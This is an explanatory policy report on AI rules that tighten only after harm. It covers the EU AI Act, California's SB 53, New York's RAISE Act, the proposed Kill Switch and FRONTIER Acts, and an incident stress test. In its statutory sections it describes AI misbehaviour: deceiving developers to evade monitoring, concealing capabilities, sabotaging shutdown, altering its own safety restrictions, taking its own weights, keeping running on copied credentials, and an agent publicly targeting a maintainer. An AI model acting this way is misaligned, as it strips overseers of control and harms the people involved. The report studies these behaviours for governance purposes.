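# AI Deployment Rules That Tighten Only After Harm

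## What is a rule that tightens only after harm?

A rule that tightens only after harm lets a company release an AI system under light limits and imposes stricter ones once somebody has shown that the system caused an actual injury or loss. The condition for imposing the stricter limits is a harm trigger. A legislature can write such a rule into a statute, a regulator can attach it to a licence, or a company can adopt it as its own policy. Other rules tighten after earlier warning signs, such as a worrying test result or a near miss.

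These rules exist partly because testing before release has limits. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests cover the failures testers anticipate, under controlled conditions, while real use can produce others, for instance through hostile attacks or unplanned uses. People therefore continue to learn what a system does during deployment, when it is released for real use.

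This report uses an invented example throughout. A provider sells access to an AI agent, software that takes a goal in plain language and carries out the steps itself. The agent can send email, edit a customer's files and make payments, and any business may sign up. Under the rule, after the first confirmed injury or loss, the provider must disable the capability the agent was using when the harm occurred. After a second, the provider may serve no more than 1,000 businesses. After a third, it must withdraw the service.

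### The parts of the rule

The rule usually starts with some light limits. The agent's provider might have to keep logs, provide an address for complaints and cap single payments at $250,000. Under a pure harm trigger, these limits stay the same until someone confirms a harm, regardless of what tests or near accidents show.

The drafter then has to decide which harms count. Many texts start from the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports,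 also accepts alleged harms and near harms, but neither is enough for a harm trigger. Some classifications also separate tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The agent-service rule counts only tangible harm, defined as a physical injury or a financial loss above $10,000 to a customer or anyone else, so a user's distress does not tighten the limits.

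A rule that tightens after the first, second and third harms also needs a way to count them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and recalls, and counts separate occurrences of the same kind separately. People could still disagree about some cases, such as a single flaw that makes the agent pay forged invoices at forty businesses over one weekend. The agent would lose the power to make payments if this counted as one episode, but the provider would have to withdraw the service if it counted as forty occurrences.

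Grouping incidents can make a response more or less likely. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-part procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tests it on ten cases. The procedure groups incidents that share a root cause, so that many small harms can add up to a severe one. Under a rule that tightens after three harms, the same grouping would count forty losses with a shared cause as one harm, which is too few to tighten the rule. For the agent service, we assume that losses with the same technical cause within thirty days count as one harm.

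Somebody must also establish that the harm happened and that the AI system was a cause of it. Showing that the system was a cause is called attribution, and the usual test is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. The provider, a regulator, a court or an independent investigator could make these findings. The standard of proof could range from a credible allegation, through the "more likely than not" of civil courts, to the near certainty that criminal courts require. Gomez and colleagues put attribution at the first gate of their procedure and attach a level of confidence to the answer.

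Two of the ten cases in Gomez and colleagues' analysis fail that test. In the first, Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In the second, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues classed the AI in that case as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as contributing to the deaths.

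In the example, a regulator confirms a harm if the agent more likely than not caused it. Suppose a wholesaler's agent pays a forged invoice for $200,000. The loss is clear, but it is harder to attribute to the agent, because an employee may have told the agent to skip its checks, and the forger might have fooled a human clerk too. The regulator reads the logs, finds that the agent ignored a check the wholesaler had set up, and confirms the harm.

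The response lag is the time from the first harm until stricter limits take effect. If the agent pays the invoice on 3 March, the regulator confirms the harm on 20 May and the provider switches payments off on 1 June, the response lag is 90 days. During those 90 days, the agent keeps making payments for every other customer.

A tightening step is one of a series of increasingly strict limits, from reduced access to full withdrawal. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a classification of real responses to AI incidents, separates restrictions on the product, such as disabling a feature, from restrictions on its market, such as delistings, procurement bans and voluntary halts to sales. Switching off the agent's payments changes the product, while a cap on users only reduces the number of businesses that depend on it. The example moves up one step for each harm, whatever its size, so a loss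 of $10,001 has the same effect as a death. A drafter could instead tie the steps to severity, as Gomez and colleagues do with a scale on which only the top two levels, "severe" and "catastrophic", count towards escalation.

Finally, the rule needs a condition for relaxing the limits. Without one, every step is permanent. In the example, the agent's provider gets the payment power back once it has shown the regulator what went wrong, fixed it, and then gone six months without another confirmed harm. The drafter must also decide whether the count of confirmed harms returns to zero. In the example it does not, so the next confirmed harm still counts as the second.

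A regulator can lift a limit in this way, but some harms are permanent. A choice or harm is irreversible if nobody can later undo it without unacceptable sacrifice. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers, asking whether people can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical state and restore the state of society. The wholesaler's bank may recover the $200,000, but strangers will still have the customer records that the agent emailed to them. When a choice is hard to undo, postponing it can have what economists call option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

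### What must have happened before each kind of rule acts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the stages by which a flaw becomes a harm, and different rules take effect at different stages. A weakness in how the agent checks invoices is a hazard. When a customer connects the agent to a bank account, that hazard creates a situation in which something can go wrong. If the agent then sends a payment to a forger and the bank's fraud desk stops it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the payment goes through, it is a harm event, which is the first point at which a harm trigger can take effect.

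An early-warning trigger acts on something that precedes harm. Under such a trigger, the blocked payment alone would require the provider to switch off payments. Gomez and colleagues describe a real near miss in which security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The incident did little harm but could have done severe harm. Near misses can also be far more common than harms. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from health care that there are up to 300 times as many.

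A loss of control can also set off an early-warning trigger, for example when an administrator revokes the agent's access but the agent keeps running on copied credentials. An abnormal rate of small failures can set one off as well. If the agent normally misdirects two payments in every 10,000 and the rate rises to nine, the trigger fires even though each error is below the $10,000 line. Gomez and colleagues note that financial firms already treat fraud this way, measuring losses against a baseline and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance.

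A capability trigger takes effect when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, with the general formula that if a model has capability X, then "risk mitigations Y must be in place." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such "if-then commitments" as a key part of the safety frameworks that developers publish for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In wording quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's framework defined a capability threshold as a level, set in advance, at which a model would pose meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards and so would need stronger ones.

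For the agent service, testers might check on an isolated network whether the agent can break into another company's systems. If it can, the provider must narrow its powers, even if no customer's agent has ever tried. But a capability trigger, like a harm trigger, covers only what its drafters wrote into it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes an example from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" after evaluations in which it completed two of ten runs of a cyber test, and introduced deployment safeguards and a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six of ten, but this activated no protocol under Anthropic's scaling policy, which, according to the paper, had no threshold for cyber capability.

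A staged rule, fixed before deployment, lets a system reach more users or gain more powers only after it passes set tests. The agent might begin with fifty businesses and permission only to read files. After passing tests on forged documents and hostile instructions, it could send email for 1,000 businesses, and after another round of tests it could make payments for anyone. Under the three kinds of trigger, by contrast, the service starts out open to everyone and is restricted only after bad news. If nobody runs any tests, a capability trigger therefore leaves the service open to everyone, while a staged rule keeps it at fifty businesses.

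### Reporting, restriction and liability

When the wholesaler loses its $200,000, the provider may face duties to report the incident, restrict the service and pay. A jurisdiction can impose any of these without the others, though people often treat them as a single duty.

A duty to report obliges the provider to tell an authority what happened. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days for reporting serious incidents. The report by itself changes nothing about the agent. Wei and Heim treat the recipient's response as a separate design choice. The recipient may share the information, disclose it publicly, order an audit or take regulatory action. Some reporting systems deliberately exclude punishment. In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. People report more freely because NASA removes identifying details from reports and the aviation regulator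 cannot, with certain exceptions, use them for enforcement.

A duty to restrict governs what the provider may do from then on. Switching off payments protects the next customer but doesn't compensate the wholesaler. To get its money back, the wholesaler must rely on liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm. It may win its case and recover the full sum while the agent keeps paying invoices elsewhere. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, found that compensation was the only response that gave the people affected a direct material remedy. Kaminski observes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that regulation aimed at risks typically has no mechanism for compensating injured people.

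A harm-triggered rule, as used here, is a duty to restrict. It will usually depend on a duty to report, because a regulator cannot count harms it doesn't know about.

### Triggers written in advance, and regulation before and after the fact

A legislature that reacts to a scandal also tightens the rules after harm, but it chooses its response only then. If no rule exists when the agent pays the forged invoice, lawmakers may ban agent payments two years later, pass some other law, or do nothing. When a trigger is written in advance, the drafters have already chosen the condition and the steps, so the regulator only has to find the facts. How firm that choice is depends on who can rewrite it. Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026 and, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records, dropped its commitment to pause model development if safety measures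 were inadequate.

Lawyers and economists call regulation ex ante ("before the fact") if it governs an activity before harm occurs, and ex post ("after the fact") if it acts once harm has occurred. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of restaurant sprinklers. An inspector checks for them whether or not there has ever been a fire, while a court hearing a negligence claim asks about them only after a fire has done harm. Many fields use both kinds of regulation, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, calls joint use. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of American drug makers, who must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it and are liable for injuries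 afterwards. Staged rules and capability triggers are ex ante, and so are early-warning triggers, even though they may act long after release. A harm trigger is ex post for the wholesaler, who has already lost the money, but ex ante for customers who have not yet lost any.

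## Which AI rules wait for harm, and would they notice it?

No law adopted in the EU, California or New York works like the rule for the agent service, in which each confirmed harm brings a fixed, stricter limit. In California and New York, developers must report a serious harm. The EU's AI Act also requires a report, but the powers to restrict a system depend mainly on the risk it poses. The closest match is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress that would let the federal government suspend or shut down a large AI system after certain incidents, though most of the incidents it lists need not have hurt anyone.

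### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues point out that all four outcomes require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

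Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must notify the national regulator within 15 days of learning about a serious incident, within ten days if somebody died, and within two if critical infrastructure failed. It must then investigate and correct the fault. The regulator has seven days from the notification to take measures under the EU's general product rules. Those measures include withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. A harm can therefore lead to a restriction, but the Act doesn't specify in advance which restriction follows which harm.

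Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. These developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The article does not impose any restriction when an incident is reported.

The Act's main powers to restrict AI are in Articles 79 and 93, and neither requires harm to have happened. Under Article 79, a national regulator must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system also breaks the Act's rules, the regulator orders the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can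 demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A bad test result or a near miss could be enough under either article, so both are closer to capability and early-warning triggers than to rules that wait for harm. They also leave more to the regulator's judgement than a trigger with a fixed consequence would.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

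Even with every article of the Act in force, a regulator might never hear of the wholesaler's $200,000 loss. Software that pays invoices is probably not a high-risk system, so the loss would be reportable only if the agent ran on a general-purpose model with systemic risk and $200,000 qualified as "serious harm to property", for which the Act sets no figure.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

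- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

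Only the deception category works without a confirmed harm, as Gomez and colleagues observe. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights to a server abroad, the theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. (SB 53 defines the term twice. The definition in its whistleblower provisions, which Gomez and colleagues cite, also accepts damage to property.)

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

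Gomez and colleagues object that these thresholds leave out incidents of moderate severity, such as a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but kills nobody and costs less than $1 billion. They are right about that case, but the high thresholds don't apply throughout the statute. One bodily injury is enough when someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model. Most everyday failures of a product on sale involve neither, so the high thresholds do apply to them.

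Under SB 53, the developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to report. The law gives no state body the power to restrict the model afterwards.

New York's legislature started from a broader definition. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, counted any known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damages. It also counted some events that hurt nobody, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of such harm. These included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Stolen weights could therefore have triggered a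 report straight away.

Amendments in 2026 moved the definition towards California's but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, an incident leads to a report, and the fines are for failing to meet the law's duties.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act would connect incidents to restrictions. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at cloud market prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could update these definitions every year. The agent service would be covered only if its provider had grown very large.

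The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident", and one of them is a harm trigger. The system behaves in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are far below California's. The other three are early-warning triggers:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
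- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, and getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The loss-of-control wording sets no minimum severity. An agent that kept running on copied credentials would probably cause a covered incident even if it only filed receipts. Read literally, the definition could also include trivial cases in which software misunderstands what someone wanted, so its scope would depend heavily on how the department interpreted "a goal".

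A company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

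The bill also describes increasingly strict steps, from limiting the system's speed, user access or computing power, to disabling one capability, to suspending the system and shutting it down. Operations that depend on the system could move to a backup or an earlier version. These steps would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, so they could come before any incident.

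But these measures have a weaker legal footing than the emergency orders. The department only has to consider requiring companies to build the ability to take them, and the bill doesn't explicitly let it order a throttle based on a credible risk alone. The text of the emergency power requires an incident that has already happened, although the sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a capability trigger.

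Once a company receives an order, it must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic record of how the system ran), tell operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. The department can fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general duties and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

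A covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is meant to spare developers a shutdown order for bad behaviour they provoke in a laboratory, but it causes trouble when a test affects systems outside the laboratory. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), notes that the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not cover it.

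The answer depends on where a test ends. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which an agent has arguably left once it enters another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase. A model still under development may also not meet the separate requirement that the company offer the technology to others.

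Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats on 3 January. At an event on 8 October, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supported requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill doesn't pass in time, its sponsors must introduce it again in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

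### The FRONTIER Act

A rival bill from the same week would let the government act earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for two of them: unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred.

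Separately from these reports, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The threshold is again more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but the harm need not have happened. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours if it found such a risk.

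A provisional order, which the Secretary could issue before completing a full finding, would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days unless the government renewed it, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who violated one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

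A developer could therefore face a shutdown order under the FRONTIER Act before anyone is hurt, or under the Kill Switch Act after a loss of control that hurt nobody. The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order under the Kill Switch Act would be based on a past incident, so it may fall outside that clause, but a developer could challenge the order in court.

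The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" exempts the duties that California and New York have already enacted. The bill's two lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which more protective state laws would survive, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no bill text to match it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and records that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee on 23 July.

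### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues used their procedure to find out which incidents such definitions miss. The procedure does not restrict any system, but using it also requires deciding which events count.

The procedure asks eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many exclude military uses?
3. Is the incident so dangerous that it needs escalation before any harm appears? The list is short: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.
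4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, could the same failure happen elsewhere?

The answers determine whether the incident goes to international coordination ("escalate"), leads to shared information or support ("alert"), or needs no international response ("discard"). The researchers worked through ten incidents on paper to identify which question would have triggered a response to each, and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

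| What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A China-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexual deepfakes of real people with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook | Alert |
| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of a mental health crisis, with reports of hospital admissions and deaths | Escalate |
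| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities broke up an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not pass on warning signs before a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written fake news | Escalate |
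| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on incidents like the espionage campaign, which had a clear beginning, severe effects and an identifiable role for AI. The deepfakes and the mental health cases were harder, and escalated only because the procedure grouped the individual cases.

Even then the result is less secure than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping got both cases past the severity question, which requires level 4 out of 5, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add categories together. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity do not fit descriptions that count casualties and costs. The decision to escalate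 seems to have depended partly on the researchers' own view that the harm was severe, which they support by citing regulators' reactions.

Gomez and colleagues use these cases to identify four patterns that cause current rules to miss harm. The first is requiring confirmed harm before responding to dangers that call for earlier action. A developer may see someone use its model to work on a weapon, or discover that the model's weights are gone, and never learn what happened next because the harm occurs outside its systems. People who could recognise the harm, such as doctors or the police, cannot see the event that led to it. Gomez and colleagues recommend acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect. The World Health Organization's rules take this approach to smallpox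 by requiring notification of even a single case.

Some rules use legal standards that nobody can measure. To report an infringement of fundamental rights under the EU Act, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but so high that a great deal of harm falls below them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs technology failures at financial firms. It uses several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

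The remaining two patterns are judging each incident separately and treating continuous harm as if it came in separate events. Both concern harm that builds up from many small cases.

### Many small harms

At the peak, Grok's users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, according to AI Forensics figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. They rate a single image at severity 2 or 3, and the whole pattern of millions of images at 4 or 5. California's SB 53 applies its threshold to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. No single image comes close to causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even the total would probably not count, because making such images is not one of the three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk under the law.

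The same gap exists in the rule for the agent service. Suppose one flaw makes the agent overpay invoices at 400 businesses, and each loses $9,000. The total is $3.6 million, eighteen times what the wholesaler lost. But no single loss is above $10,000, so the regulator counts no harm and the limits don't change. The rule's grouping clause doesn't help, because it only merges harms that already count.

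Drafters could fix this by requiring losses to be added up before the threshold is applied. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. The Kill Switch Act may allow something similar, because its harm trigger refers to "conduct" that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage and doesn't require a single incident. The department could arguably count damage spread over many customers.

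Adding cases together is harder when the harm is continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a separate 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The number of people in some kind of crisis is therefore probably larger than 500,000.

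No one knows how many of these users ChatGPT has harmed. Some people with psychosis would use a popular chatbot even if it did them no harm. Nobody can say whether a particular user's crisis would have happened without the conversations, so the usual test of attribution is inconclusive. Researchers might still find an effect across the group, for instance if crises became more common among heavy users than among similar people who rarely use chatbots. A harm trigger that requires proof for each injured person would exclude that evidence.

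Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms with no clear start or end "standing conditions." Rules triggered by events handle these harms badly. If any ongoing harm counts as an event, the trigger is met every day and stops being informative, but if only a distinct event counts, the trigger is never met.

One proposal is to act instead on an abnormal change in how common or severe a harm is, so that small failures would serve as an early warning. This would require agreed categories of harm, then continuous measurement, then a set tolerance. None of these exists yet across the industry. Anthropic, for example, examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that users were losing control over their own judgements or actions. Severe potential for this appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That study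 and OpenAI's measured overlapping but different things, and each was a one-off. Until regulators set common baselines, each company will in effect choose its own.

The stress test is weak evidence. Gomez and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference workshop in 2026, and they tested a procedure they had written on ten cases they had chosen. No independent panel decided beforehand which cases deserved escalation, so the results don't show how often the procedure is right. The researchers accept that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. Their criticism of the statutes is better supported, since anyone can check it against the legal texts.

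### What the incident records show

A larger study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), examines whether reports of AI failures show any sign that companies carried out the duties in such rules. It started from the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. Software then searched the reports for keywords and other signs that companies had followed nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a voluntary risk framework published by NIST, the American standards agency.

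Of the incidents assessed under the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. There was also no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires after release in 77.1% of all the incidents. In 57.5% of incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

The study calls the missing cases "non-compliant", but this doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted its Act in 2024, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. Companies may also have filed confidential reports that no journalist saw. One of the study's headline figures, that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, is especially doubtful because that duty is missing from the study's table of the nine provisions it coded.

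Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents in the database, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. The database relies on public reports, so it must miss many problems that companies found and fixed quietly, and the true share detected by companies is probably higher.

Mumtaz and colleagues also find that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They take this as a sign that internal monitoring improves compliance, but warn that well-run companies may simply do both. A more basic problem is that they judged whether a company had been monitoring partly by how the incident was detected, so a large gap was almost guaranteed.

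If outsiders notice most of the failures that become public, a harm trigger that counts only the provider's reports will miss many of them. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report critical safety incidents too, but it would require the Commerce Department to review developers' reports and not the public's.

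## Why wait for harm before tightening?

If companies and regulators overlook many harms, a rule that tightens only after harm needs a strong justification. Defenders of such rules argue that acting earlier imposes definite burdens to prevent dangers nobody has measured, that tests before release are poor predictors of what a model will do in use, and that the threat of lawsuits already makes developers careful.

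### Certain costs and uncertain dangers

Californians fought over the first argument in 2024. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps against any such ability, and be able to shut down models still in their possession. These duties would have applied whether or not a model had hurt anyone.

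Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to the bill in a letter of 7 August 2024 to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped create weapons, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She added that no standardised test could yet confirm that a model could cause "critical harm", the bill's term for such disasters. The bill's drawbacks seemed clearer to her. She argued that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

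Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, made a similar case to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them as saying that methods for understanding AI risks "are still in their infancy." A coalition went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, but wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

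The strongest argument for waiting is that an early rule can be both costly and badly targeted. It imposes costs on every developer from the first day, including those whose models would never have hurt anyone. If the danger turns out to be small, the public will have borne those costs for nothing. Even if the danger turns out to be large, the rule may target the wrong failure, whereas legislators who wait can write a rule for a failure they have seen.

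Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with biological and other weapons as a potential threat from their models. He added that lawmakers who insisted on completely clear standards would never pass anything. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 the bare minimum for effective regulation.

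Lofgren and Wiener disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. She wanted signs that models had caused harm, and he offered signs that they might soon be capable of it. Her standard works poorly for rare disasters, because a run of successes can hide a high failure rate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if 28% of launches failed, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. A clean record with AI is even weaker evidence about the next model, because developers keep changing what the models can do.

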